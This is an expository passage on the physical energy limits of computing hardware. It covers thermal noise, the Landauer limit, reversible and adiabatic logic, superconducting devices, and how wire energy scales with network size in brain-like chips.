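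These noise limits still allow digital hardware to match the brain's efficiency. A synaptic event at 29 femtojoules uses as much energy as 110,000 switches at 63 kT each, far more switches than a simple 8-bit operation should need.

### Why real signals use more

Frank and Edwards report that, according to the industry's roadmap, the energy of a typical logic signal should level off at about 0.2 femtojoules around 2030. This is 48,000 kT, or about 760 times the 63 kT in the example. If all 10^11 switches used that much in every cycle, the chip would need 20 kilowatts, compared with 26 watts at 63 kT.

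Despite this large gap, Frank and Edwards estimated in 2023 that conventional logic used only about eight times the energy at which thermal noise becomes a problem. The roadmap included a twofold reduction, and they thought a further fourfold reduction might be possible.

The two figures are consistent because a logic signal involves much more than one electron behind one barrier. At 0.7 volts, a 0.2-femtojoule signal consists of a few thousand electrons. Most of them charge wires and other parts of the circuit that do no switching. A gate's output usually drives several other gates (called fan-out), and designers enlarge transistors to drive these loads quickly. Frank and Edwards put the combined overhead at a factor of 30 to 40.

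The rest of the energy goes to the transistors. An inverter, the simplest gate, has two transistors, each with one to four channels. With an overhead of 35 and three channels per transistor, the 48,000 kT works out to about 230 kT per channel. Another fourfold reduction would leave just under 60 kT, close to the figure in the reliability example.

A channel also holds more than one electron, and the barrier has to stop all of them. Reducing the current by a factor of r when the switch is off requires raising the barrier by at least kT ln r for every electron in the channel. For a factor of a million, this is about 14 kT per electron.

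The eightfold figure is a rough estimate of where noise starts to cause problems. Frank and Edwards thought that fluctuations in a single channel could disturb a device over short times, but they left open how much further designers could reduce energy use. Better wiring or lower fan-out would also save energy without bringing the channels closer to the noise level.

An eightfold improvement would cut the energy of an 8-bit operation on Nvidia's H100 to between 22 and 32 femtojoules. Frank and Edwards noted that this is about the same as their estimate for a synaptic event.

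### Kish's forecast

Laszlo Kish of Texas A&M University expected thermal noise to cause trouble much earlier, writing in *End of Moore's law* (2002) that it could break Moore's law "within 6-8 years, or earlier".

The random motion of electrons makes the voltage on any capacitance C fluctuate, typically by σ = √(kT/C). Smaller circuits have less capacitance, so their voltages fluctuate more. The typical fluctuation is about 2 millivolts at 1 femtofarad and 20 millivolts at a hundredth of that capacitance. As circuits shrank, designers also lowered supply voltages to limit heat. This reduced the noise margin, which is how far a voltage can stray before a circuit reads a 1 as a 0. Circuits also became faster, so noise had more chances per second to exceed the margin.

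If the margin is U, the voltage crosses it at a rate roughly equal to the circuit's bandwidth times exp(−U²/2σ²). For the chip with 10^11 switches to make one error a year, U has to be about 11 times σ. Since σ² = kT/C, this means ½CU² ≈ 63 kT, the same condition as for the two-well switch.

*Noise threatens Moore's Law* (Dumé, 2002) reported that transistors then measured about 100 nanometres and that Kish expected the limit to take effect at around 40. A later paper by Kish, *Noise-based communication and computing* (2008), lowered the limit to about 30 nanometres and said that chips might shrink past it but would be much less reliable.

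The forecast assumed that clock speeds would keep rising and voltages would keep falling. Both trends stopped in the mid-2000s, because leakage made lower voltages impractical before noise did. Voltages stayed at several hundred millivolts, which left a large noise margin. A 0.2-femtojoule signal at 0.7 volts fluctuates by roughly 3 millivolts, so it needs a margin of about 36 millivolts, a twentieth of the supply voltage.

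In *Computation using Noise-based Logic* (2010), Kish and two co-authors wrote that Moore's law had broken even earlier than predicted, partly because of leakage. They used "Moore's law" to mean rising clock speeds with power and errors under control. The number of transistors per chip kept growing, as IBM's 2026 technology shows.

Kish's argument still applies to circuits that run on very low voltages. According to *Large deviations theory for noisy non-linear electronics* (2022), logic can in principle work with a supply of only about 26 millivolts at room temperature, but thermal noise then becomes a fundamental problem. The usual bell-curve model of noise also fails for rare, large fluctuations in such circuits, according to the same paper. Those fluctuations determine whether a chip can stay within a limit of one error a year.

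Even at low voltages, differences between transistors can use up the noise margin before noise does. *Variability-Aware Noise-Induced Dynamic Instability of Ultra-Low-Voltage SRAM Bitcells* (2024) describes simulations of memory cells in which two transistors differed from their intended values by 55 to 59 millivolts in opposite directions. This left a noise margin of 1 to 5 millivolts, and thermal noise eventually flipped the cells. Electrons trapped near the channel, which experimenters have studied in small transistors, also add noise.

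Some engineers want to use the noise. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Non-Linear Electronic Circuits* (2020) shows that lowering a memory cell's supply voltage reduces the heat it produces but makes spontaneous flips exponentially more common. It proposes a circuit that uses these flips to generate random bits. The circuit would use about 0.02 femtojoules per bit, compared with 2 femtojoules for an earlier magnetic device.

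### The Landauer limit

The heat limits described so far assume that all of a signal's energy turns into heat whenever the signal changes. Ordinary chips work this way, but physics does not require it.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, asked which steps of a computation must produce heat. He concluded that only erasing a bit does, whereas Leo Szilard and Léon Brillouin had thought that reading one did. In a short derivation by Lent and colleagues, a bit that may be 0 or 1 has two possible states before erasure and one after, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which means they receive at least kT ln 2 of heat.

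The Landauer limit has the same value as the lowest barrier in the two-well model, kT ln 2. The barrier must be higher than this to keep the electron in place, while the Landauer limit is the minimum heat released and applies only when information is lost. A circuit can use a signal of 63 kT or 48,000 kT, pass the energy on, and in principle turn almost none of it into heat.

Ordinary logic gates erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

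In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can be made reversible. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backwards, which returns the intermediate bits to their starting values without erasing them. This takes extra steps and extra memory to hold the intermediate results until the machine has finished.

### Adiabatic switching

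Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit can also charge and discharge its wires without producing much heat. In an ordinary circuit, a transistor suddenly connects a wire of capacitance C to a supply at voltage V. A charge of CV flows, so the supply provides CV² of energy. The wire stores half of this. The other half becomes heat in the transistor, however small its resistance, because the charge falls through the voltage difference between the supply and the wire. When the wire discharges to ground, the stored half becomes heat too.

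Adiabatic switching uses a supply whose voltage rises gradually, over a time T. The wire's voltage follows closely behind, so there is never much difference between them. The current is CV/T, and a current I through a resistance R for a time T produces I²RT of heat, which gives

heat = (RC/T) × CV².

Charging a circuit with a gradual voltage ramp of duration T produces 2RC/T times the heat of sudden charging, where RC is the circuit's response time. A ramp 20 times as long as the response time therefore cuts the heat to a tenth. Afterwards the supply ramps down and recovers the charge.

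Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, list two rules for adiabatic circuits. A transistor must not turn on while there is a voltage across it, and it must not turn off while current is flowing through it. Breaking either rule produces heat that a slower ramp does not reduce. Erasing a bit breaks the rules, so in a real adiabatic circuit it dissipates far more energy than the Landauer limit. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, puts the loss at a full CV² discharge.

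The obvious drawback is slowness. At half the speed, each operation produces half as much heat, so power falls to a quarter. Two half-speed chips can therefore do the work of one full-speed chip while using half the power in total. In an interview with FirstPrinciples, Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, made this argument for AI, whose calculations divide easily among many chips. This approach requires buying twice as many chips.

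Leakage limits how much energy can be saved by slowing an operation down. The heat from charging falls as 1/T, where T is the operation's duration, but transistors leak throughout the operation, so the leakage loss grows in proportion to T. The total is lowest when the two losses are equal.

Frank and Edwards included leakage when they estimated the possible gains from adiabatic logic. They built approximate models of the transistors that the industry's roadmap projected for 2022 to 2037, set a limit on power per unit area, and adjusted the voltage, frequency and density of gates to get the most switching within that limit. At standard voltages, adiabatic logic did up to 21 times as much switching as conventional logic. With each at its best voltage, it did up to 104 times as much. The largest advantage, 405-fold, came from running both at 0.245 volts, the best voltage for the adiabatic circuit.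 At that voltage, the conventional circuit used 40 attojoules per switching event and the adiabatic one about 0.1 attojoules, or 24 kT.

The 405-fold gain applies to a chip with a total power of 0.01 watts, and the advantage shrinks as the power per unit area rises. Many such chips together could do a lot of work if they were cheap. The estimate also assumes that noise causes no problems at a channel energy of 27 kT, which is below the level where Frank and Edwards themselves expected them. It leaves out leakage through the gate insulator and the extra circuitry that reversible logic needs.

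Łukowski and colleagues got a much smaller gain from more detailed simulations of a design that recovers only part of the energy. In small circuits built on a commercial 16-nanometre process, the design cut energy use by a factor of up to about five, at reduced frequencies and raised supply voltages. Some charge always stayed behind, because the transistor that returns it to the supply stops conducting once the voltage falls below its threshold. Transistors with a lower threshold recovered more charge but leaked more, and below about 100 MHz the extra leakage outweighed the benefit.

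The circuits were also larger than ordinary ones. An inverter took six transistors instead of two. A circuit for comparing two 4-bit numbers needed 22 gates, half of which only delayed signals to keep them in step. Each gate charged and discharged in every cycle, even when its data had not changed. An ordinary gate uses little energy when its inputs stay the same, which is an advantage in a brain-like network where most neurons are silent.

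### The dispute over resistance

Zhirnov and Cavin doubted that adiabatic methods could avoid the loss. They argued that changing a barrier's height means moving charge, which amounts to charging a capacitor, and that this always produces heat because every circuit has some resistance. They concluded that raising or lowering a barrier always uses up an amount of energy proportional to its height.

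Craig Lent, who led the Notre Dame group, accepted that resistance always causes some loss but denied that this sets a minimum, because the loss keeps shrinking as the circuit runs more slowly. He compared resistance to friction in a heat engine. Engineers can keep reducing friction, though never eliminate it, whereas the Carnot limit on the engine's efficiency would remain even without friction.

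The formula for adiabatic charging supports Lent. At a given speed the heat is proportional to the signal energy, as Zhirnov and Cavin maintained, but the proportionality factor is 2RC/T, where T is the ramp time, so a longer ramp can make the heat as small as one likes. A longer ramp also slows the circuit. Lent acknowledged that adiabatic transistor circuits might be too slow for most uses, and had more hope for molecules that switch in about a tenth of a picosecond.

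Lent and colleagues had calculated how circuits of such molecules would behave. In their design, called quantum-dot cellular automata, the position of charge within each molecule represents a bit, and neighbouring molecules influence one another through electric fields, without current flowing between them. An outside field acts as a clock, moving each molecule gradually in and out of a neutral state. The group solved the equations of motion for a few small circuits running at 100 GHz in contact with a warm environment. Moving a bit along a line produced less than kT ln 2 of heat, while an OR gate that erased information produced about 7 kT. The same gate produced less than kT ln 2 when the clock held the inputs in place and then undid the operation in reverse order.

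This is good evidence against a universal minimum energy for switching, but it comes from a model. The working circuits the group described at the time used small pieces of aluminium and had to be kept extremely cold.

### Test chips and superconducting devices

Engineers have been building adiabatic chips since the 1990s. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that made test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell.

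DeBenedictis mainly blames the power supply. An adiabatic chip moves about as much energy in and out of its wires as an ordinary chip, and the supply has to recover that energy and return it every cycle. Most designs use a resonator, in which energy swings back and forth between the chip's capacitance and an inductor (usually a coil of wire). Any resistance in the inductor turns part of the energy into heat on each swing, which can cancel the energy saved in the logic.

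Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. Michael Frank, who had joined the company from Sandia National Laboratories, described it as the first to combine reversible logic with a resonant power supply on the chip. It used around 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Before the chip arrived, Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that simulations had suggested a 50% saving. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune in May that early component tests pointed to a similar saving.

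Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of an EE Times article, reports that a plain set of capacitors on the chip used 1.77 times less energy than with an ordinary supply, and an adder used 1.41 times less. The adder's 29% saving agrees with Science News. The chip was made with a 22-nanometre process and ran at 500 MHz. Earley told Clarke that the team had kept the logic simple and focused more on the resonator.

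DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. But a 30% saving is far smaller than the hundredfold gains in Frank's simulations, and an ordinary chip made with a newer process could save as much.

DeBenedictis proposes making the inductors from superconductors, which have almost no resistance. The inductors would store energy in the motion of electrons instead of in a magnetic field, so they could be much smaller. One layer would be enough for a chip that controls a quantum computer and already operates at about 4 kelvin. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor, would need hundreds of layers.

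Superconducting devices come much closer to the Landauer limit than silicon does. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that lost 24 kT per junction, the basic switching element.

An experiment in October 2026 came closer still, with a device much like the two-well switch. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) used a vortex, a tiny whirl of current, in a strip of niobium at 4.2 kelvin. Irregularities in the metal gave the vortex two places to rest. The group pushed it back and forth with an alternating current and tracked its position with a magnetic sensor on a sharp tip. They calculated the work done in each cycle from how far the motion lagged behind the force. For one pair of resting places, moving the vortex across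 on every swing took as little as four times the Landauer limit per cycle at that temperature. Some other measurements were below the limit, which is possible because the steady back-and-forth drive did not erase a bit. The group's simulations suggested that erasing one would take less than ten times the limit.

Refrigeration offsets much of the gain. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules to remove one joule of heat at 4.2 kelvin, and real ones need several times more. Amir (2026) made the same point in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* about the device's claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips.

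The vortex also had to stay in place to store a bit. In the pair of resting places that took the most work, the barrier was so high that the vortex would essentially never cross it unaided. In the pair that needed only four times the limit under a strong push, the barrier was low enough for heat alone to move the vortex during the experiment, so it could not have stored a bit for long.

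## Theory of wiring: how energy and heat grow with the number of units

Most of the charge in a logic signal goes into wires rather than transistors, so better transistors would save only part of the energy. Shrinking also improves wires less than it improves transistors.

### Energy and delay in a wire

Each time the signal on a wire changes, ½CV² of energy becomes heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. The wire forms a capacitor with the metal around it, and C is proportional to the wire's length, so sending a signal twice as far takes twice the energy.

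Capacitance per millimetre depends on a wire's proportions, such as its height compared with the gap to its neighbour. If engineers make wires thinner and move them closer together by the same factor, each millimetre uses about as much energy as before at the same voltage. Transistors, however, become more efficient as they shrink. *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing* (Shalf, 2025) concludes that moving data is starting to use more energy than computing with it.

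Charging a wire also takes time, roughly its resistance multiplied by its capacitance. Both grow with length, so a wire ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to charge. A copper wire 1 millimetre long, 10 nanometres wide and 20 nanometres high has a resistance of about 85,000 ohms, even at the resistivity of bulk copper. With a typical capacitance of 150 femtofarads, it takes about 13 nanoseconds to charge, or 13 cycles of a 1 GHz clock. Chips therefore send long-distance signals through thicker wires, which take up more room, and through amplifiers called repeaters, which use more energy.

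Dennard's group found that a wire's delay stays the same if the wire shrinks in every direction. But a wire that has to cross the whole chip cannot get shorter, so halving its width and height quadruples its resistance and therefore its delay.

Real copper wires of this size are slower than the example. An electron in copper travels about 39 nanometres between collisions, according to *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026). In a narrower wire, it also often hits the surfaces and the boundaries between crystal grains. Resistivity rises steeply near 25 nanometres, according to Islam and Hopkins (2026) in *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials*. The closest wires in the industry's planned "2.1 nm" process are 20 nanometres apart from centre to centre, which leaves about 10 nanometres for the width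 of each wire.

Copper also needs a lining to keep its atoms out of the insulator. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) reports that manufacturers cannot thin this lining below a certain point without making the wires unreliable, so the lining fills a growing share of each wire as wires narrow. Ruthenium may not need a lining, and its electrons travel only 6.7 nanometres between collisions, so narrowing the wire raises its resistivity less than it would with copper. Replacing copper with ruthenium could make the thinnest wires faster, but it would barely change the energy per bit, which depends on capacitance.

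### What it costs to move a bit

In a talk at Stanford, *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally estimated that sending a bit across a modern chip takes about 100 femtojoules per millimetre. An addition uses about 1 femtojoule per bit, as much as moving the bit 10 micrometres. On a graphics chip 28 millimetres wide, a 48-millimetre round trip takes 4.8 picojoules (4,800 femtojoules) per bit, almost as much as the 5 picojoules needed to fetch the bit from a separate memory chip. About a third of those 5 picojoules goes to wires inside the memory chip.

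The energy can also grow faster than the distance, because longer links need more repeaters and buffers. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) cites studies in which the energy grows as the distance raised to a power between 1 and 3.

Boahen states in *3D Silicon Brains* that communicating an artificial neuron's output takes 1,000 times as much energy as computing it. Dally's figures give this ratio for the energy of sending a bit 10 millimetres compared with adding it once. But a neuron with 1,000 inputs does about 1,000 additions to produce one output, so computing the output uses about as much energy as sending it 10 millimetres. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how many inputs a neuron has and how far its output travels.

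Memory takes the larger share of the energy in a network with many stored connections. At a panel at Stanford (2026), Ralph Wittig of AMD compared memory elsewhere on the circuit board, stacked memory chips beside the processor (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM), and memory bonded directly to the processor. The table also includes Dally's figures and an electrical link between neighbouring chips listed on NVIDIA's *William Dally* page.

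| Movement | Energy per bit |
|---|---|
| 10 micrometres on a chip | 1 fJ |
| 1 millimetre on a chip | 100 fJ |
| To a neighbouring chip | 190 fJ |
| From memory bonded to the processor | about 200 fJ |
| From HBM | about 3,500 fJ |
| From memory elsewhere on the board | about 12,000 fJ |

The figure for bonded memory is the least established of these. At the same panel, Sudeep Bhoja of the chip company d-Matrix reported that a test chip had achieved 350 femtojoules per bit.

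HBM uses most of its energy to move data. Wittig said that this movement, largely sideways, can take as much as 90% of its power. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a processor for AI reasoning, gives a breakdown consistent with this. Opening a row of memory cells takes 180 femtojoules per bit, and the connection to the processor takes 250. Each layer of the stack adds 148, and each millimetre travelled inside a chip adds 200. The same paper proposes a smaller memory stack that uses 1,450 femtojoules per bit instead of 3,440, but it would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte and hold only 768 megabytes. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take about 130,000 of these smaller stacks.

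HBM uses 3,500 femtojoules per bit, so fetching a one-byte weight takes 28,000 femtojoules. Estimates of the brain's energy per synaptic event range from 1 to 1,250 femtojoules, so the fetch alone uses at least 22 times as much. With 10^14 synapses and 0.7 spikes per second, fetching a weight for each event would take about 2 kilowatts. Bonded memory would reduce this to about 110 watts.

AI chips avoid much of this energy use by fetching a weight once and using it for many users' requests. A machine that ran a single brain-like network could reuse weights less often. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that memory bandwidth has grown far more slowly than arithmetic speed, so the distance between memory and processor increasingly limits performance as well as efficiency.

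### A wire for every unit

If memory sits beside the circuits that use it, the remaining energy goes to communication between units (artificial neurons). *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence* (Boahen, 2022) calculates how this energy grows with the size of a network. The analysis assumes circuit switching, which gives each unit its own wire. It also assumes that wires fill most of the space and use most of the energy, and that a signal's energy is proportional to the distance it travels.

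Boahen measures wire in units of the wiring pitch, the distance from one wire to the next. One unit of wire fills a square of that width on a flat chip, or a cube in a stack of chips. The total amount of wire, W, is therefore also the area or volume of the machine, and each side has length W^(1/D), where D is the number of dimensions. Each unit has one projection, a wire as long as a side of the machine, and n connections that each take one more unit of wire. For M units, this gives

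W = M(W^(1/D) + n).

Boahen's example has 256 units with 80 connections each. On a flat chip with sides of length L, the equation becomes L² = 256L + 20,480, so L = 320 and W = 102,400. Projections make up 80% of the wire. In a cube with sides of length L, the equation becomes L³ = 256L + 20,480, so L ≈ 30.5 and W ≈ 28,300. The connections take the same amount of wire in both, but the projections are much shorter in the cube, so it uses 3.6 times less energy.

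When M is very large and n is not, the connections hardly matter, and W ≈ M × W^(1/D). Solving for W gives

W ≈ M^(D/(D−1)),

which is M² on a flat chip and M^1.5 in a stack. Doubling the number of units therefore takes four times as much energy on a flat chip if the same share of units signals, but only about 2.8 times as much in a stack. (For large flat networks Boahen writes ½M², although the full equation gives M². The growth rate is the same.)

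Boahen mostly considers networks in which n also grows, in proportion to the length of a side. The number of synapses then grows as M² on a flat chip and M^1.5 in a stack, so the energy per synapse stays constant. Quadratic growth in energy is less of a concern in this case because the number of connections also grows quadratically. It is a greater problem for a network with a fixed number of connections per unit, because each synapse needs more wire as the network grows.

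Halving the wire pitch halves every distance and therefore the energy, but doubling the number of units on a flat chip quadruples the energy. If a generation of Moore's law made everything 1.4 times smaller and so doubled the units in a given area, such a network would use 2.8 times as much energy per pass at the same voltage.

### The 3-terawatt figure

Boahen has also claimed that under quadratic scaling, a network the size of the human brain would require 3 terawatts, close to the world's average electricity consumption. The figure does not appear in the wiring analysis and does not follow directly from its parameters.

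Boahen's graph of the scaling laws assumes a pitch of 0.1 micrometres and 100 femtojoules per millimetre, so a signal uses 10^-17 joules to travel one pitch. With 86 billion units, M² is 7.4 × 10^21. A flat chip of this kind would be 8.6 kilometres on each side and would use about 74,000 joules if every unit signalled once, or 74 kilowatts at one signal a second. To reach 3 terawatts, every unit would have to signal about 40 million times a second.

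Extrapolating from Neurogrid does not reproduce the claimed figure either. If the million-neuron machine used about 3 watts, quadratic growth to 86 billion neurons would bring the total to 22 gigawatts, less than a hundredth of that figure. The closest match, 2.6 terawatts, comes from counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons and letting each signal a billion times a second. The published analysis does not indicate that Boahen did this calculation, and a brain-like machine would not need to run at that rate.

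### Heat in a stack

Stacking shortens wires but leaves less surface to shed heat. In Boahen's model, a flat chip's heat and surface area both grow as M², so the heat per unit area stays constant. In a stack, the heat grows as M^1.5, while the surface area grows only as W^(2/3), which equals M. If every unit keeps signalling, the heat per unit area therefore grows as √M.

To prevent this, the share of units that signal has to fall as 1/√M. For example, going from 10,000 units to 100 million would require a share 100 times smaller. Boahen assumes layers of √M units, so the number that can signal in each layer stays fixed as the layers grow. The energy per pass then grows in proportion to M. Signaling is also sparse in the cortex, where Lennie estimates that only one in 312 neurons can send a strong signal at a time. Boahen proposes copying this sparse signaling with artificial dendrites that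 respond to the order in which a few signals arrive.

A designer can also limit heat by running the machine more slowly. With Boahen's parameters, a stack of 86 billion units would be a cube about 3 centimetres wide, and its wires would use about 0.25 joules if every unit signalled once. If every unit signalled ten times per second, the wires would use 2.5 watts, which is easy to remove as heat. At a billion signals per second, they would use 250 megawatts. Cooling all six faces at 300 watts per square centimetre would remove only about 16 kilowatts, enough for roughly one unit in 16,000 to signal in each cycle. The limit applies mainly to stacks that run at the speed of ordinary chips. These figures leave out the energy used by the memory and the transistors, and heat from the middle of a stack must also pass through the layers around it.

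Some designers have planned very tall stacks within an ordinary chip's power budget. Shalf's talk includes a proposal by Berkeley and Stanford researchers for a 1,000-layer chip that simulates fluids. It would do the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second in 300 square millimetres while using less than 200 watts, or about 70 watts per square centimetre. Each small processor represents one point in the fluid and exchanges data only with its neighbours, so it needs no wires across the chip.

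### Sharing the wires

Packet switching replaces the individual projections with messages that travel over shared wires. Each message carries the address of the unit that sent it, which takes log₂M bits for M units, or about 20 bits for a million. In Boahen's version, crossbars (grids of wires with a synapse at each crossing) form a flat array, and each crossbar passes messages to its four nearest neighbours.

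Sharing wires reduces the area from M² to roughly M^1.5, apart from the wires that carry addresses. The sides of the chip then grow as M^0.75, and so does the distance each message travels. Since a message consists of about log₂M signals, the energy for all M units grows as

log₂(M) × M^1.75.

The energy used by packet switching grows more slowly than M², but the addresses make small networks use more energy than they would with circuit switching. Boahen calculates that packet switching uses less energy only above about 2 × 10^5 units. The advantage grows slowly, and at 100 million units Boahen's formula gives packet switching about a third of the energy of circuit switching.

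Boahen concludes that a circuit-switched stack, whose energy grows as M^1.5, does better than either kind of flat chip. The comparison leaves out a packet-switched stack, which would also benefit from shorter distances. Most large neuromorphic machines use packet switching, partly because engineers can change the network by editing a table of addresses instead of moving wires.

### How far signals have to travel

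Boahen's laws depend on the assumption that every unit's output has to cross the whole machine. Ordinary circuits do not work this way. Around 1960 E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, noticed a pattern in the number of connections between blocks of a computer's logic and the rest of the machine. A block of B gates has about

T = kB^p

external connections, where k and p are constants. This is Rent's rule. If gates connected to one another at random, p would be close to 1, because most connections from any block would lead outside it. In real logic circuits p is typically between 0.5 and 0.8, because designers place gates that communicate with each other close together.

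Rent's rule gives another way to derive the scaling laws. If a machine of M units is cut in half, about M^p wires cross the cut. On a flat chip, the cut is a line that must be long enough for the wires to pass side by side, so the length of a side grows as M^p and the area as M^(2p). In a stack, the wires cross a surface, so the area of a face grows as M^p and the volume as M^(1.5p). If p = 1, these are Boahen's laws.

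| Rent exponent p | Wire on a flat chip | Wire in a stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1, most signals cross the machine | M² | M^1.5 |
| 0.75 | M^1.5 | M^1.13 |
| 0.5 | about M | M |

The total cannot grow more slowly than M, because each unit needs some space of its own. On a flat chip with p exactly 0.5, it grows slightly faster than M. The exponent makes a large difference with 86 billion units. If we set the constants to 1 and use Boahen's energy figures, a flat chip would use about 0.25 joules when every unit signals once if p = 0.75, compared with 74,000 joules if p = 1. In a stack with p = 0.75, the long wires would take less room than the connections at the synapses.

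The brain's wiring is also mostly local. When Markov, Kennedy and colleagues traced connections in the macaque cortex in 2011, about 80% of the neurons that sent fibres to a given spot lay in the same cortical area. The axons of the cerebellum's many small cells never leave it. Bassett, Bullmore and colleagues reported in 2010 that connection maps of the human brain and of the worm *C. elegans* follow Rent's rule. The brain's long fibres are a minority, but they fill most of the white matter, which makes up nearly half the volume of the cerebral hemispheres.

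Artificial networks vary more. If any unit may connect to any other, p could be close to 1, and Boahen's laws would then apply. But in many networks, each layer mainly feeds the next. An engineer could put each layer's crossbar beside the next one, so that a signal crosses two crossbars instead of the entire chip. With √M units per layer, the total wire on a flat chip would grow as M^1.5, in proportion to the number of synapses. For 100 million units, this layout would need about 3,000 times less wire than one chip-wide projection per unit. However, such a chip would be hard to adapt to a different network, and connections that skip layers would need longer wires.

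Boahen's M² law is therefore a worst case for brain-like hardware rather than a general law of wiring. His argument for stacking is more robust, because adding a third dimension shortens long wires whenever p is above one half.

### The dispute over a minimum wire energy

The total also depends on the energy per millimetre, whatever the layout. Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes disagreed about how far engineers could reduce it. Cannell had argued that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency, partly because wires have a minimum energy that neither brains nor chips can go far below. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes (2023) argued that wires have no such minimum.

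Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long. To hold a bit and pass it on reliably, each tile must use somewhat more energy than the Landauer limit. Adding up the tiles gives a minimum of roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which matches real chips. Cannell also pointed out that thin axons use about 100 femtojoules per millimetre and those with an insulating sheath about 5. Evolution and engineering had reached similar values with different materials, which Cannell took as evidence of a physical limit.

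Byrnes objected that a bit does not move along a wire by being copied from one nanometre to the next. When the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises over 0.1 nanoseconds, it rises almost equally along the whole wire, because an electrical signal can cross the wire in far less time. No section holds a separate bit that the next section has to overwrite, so the Landauer limit does not apply to each section. In the thinnest wires, resistance makes the voltage rise unevenly, but the heat is still the ordinary loss from charging a capacitor.

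According to Byrnes, chips lose so much energy in wires because transistors need a high voltage. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal well above its own thermal noise. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both, and since energy grows with the square of the voltage, they use roughly a million times more energy than the wire requires.

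The noise condition from Kish's forecast supports Byrnes. It is ½CU² ≈ 63 kT, where U is the noise margin and C is the capacitance of the entire wire. A longer wire has more capacitance, so it can use a lower voltage, and the minimum energy does not grow with length. For a wire 1 millimetre long, the required margin is under 2 millivolts, and the minimum energy is hundreds of thousands of times less than Dally's 100 femtojoules.

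A commenter on Byrnes's post traced the tile model to work by Cavin, Zhirnov and colleagues, who also derived limits from the two-well switch. They applied the model to the shortest wires in a chip packed as densely as possible, where each switch's output has to reach about four others. For longer wires they used the same capacitor formula as Byrnes.

The agreement between Cannell's model and real chips could be a coincidence. Another comment cites measurements of Intel's 14 nm process, in which the best wires have a capacitance of about 150 femtofarads per millimetre. At 0.5 volts, the energy ½CV² is about 19 femtojoules per millimetre, which is within Cannell's range, but a lower choice of voltage would give a lower value.

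Another participant, using the name spxtr, offered a counterexample based on the manufacturer's figures for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces it. If 1 watt of signal enters the cable at 5 GHz, 94 milliwatts come out and the rest becomes heat. Information theory limits the cable to about 160 billion bits a second. At that rate it would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the lower end of Cannell's range. spxtr calculated this loss rather than measuring it on a working link. The cable is also nearly 3 centimetres thick, too large to fit on a chip.

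Cannell replied that he regretted calling the limit "fundamental". He now described it as a trade-off in which larger wires, slower signals or unusual materials such as carbon nanotubes can reduce the energy but have other drawbacks. The contest's organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell's view, thought the tile model was probably invalid but many of the points about trade-offs were still sensible.

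Byrnes has the better argument about physics, but Cannell's range remains a reasonable guide to near-term chips because nobody has a practical way to run chip wires at a few millivolts. Byrnes listed possible ways to do this, such as using a tiny converter to raise the voltage at each transistor, or a different kind of switch that works at a lower voltage. One candidate is a mechanical switch whose moving part carries the charge of many electrons, so that a small voltage exerts enough force to overcome thermal noise. Byrnes considered some of these ideas physically sound but did not expect commercial chips to use them soon.

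### Optical links

Light loses very little energy over the distances inside a computer, so an optical link uses energy mainly at its ends, where a device puts the signal onto a beam of light and a detector turns it back into a voltage. If this takes 1 picojoule per bit, the optical link uses less energy than a wire at Dally's 100 femtojoules per millimetre only beyond 10 millimetres. At 0.1 picojoules, the break-even distance would be 1 millimetre.

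In Boahen's model, a fixed energy per signal would make the energy of the projections grow as M instead of M² on a flat chip, but the projections would still need space. Infrared light at 1 electronvolt per photon has a wavelength of about 1.2 micrometres, and the channels that guide it cannot be much narrower. They would take up far more room than wires with a pitch of 0.1 micrometres, although one channel can carry many signals at different wavelengths.

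Cannell and Byrnes expected optical links to save little of the energy that chips use for internal wiring. Byrnes knew of no plan for optical links with low enough power to replace more than 90% of the wire length on a chip. Optical links are more useful between chips. A chart from the US defence research agency DARPA in Shalf's slides shows the power a high-performance chip uses to move data in and out rising above 300 watts. Even there, they compete with short electrical links such as Nvidia's, which uses 190 femtojoules per bit between neighbouring chips. The main advantage of optical links is over longer distances, between the boards and cabinets of a machine too large for a single stack.

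## Laboratory experiments on single-electron devices and the smallest transistors

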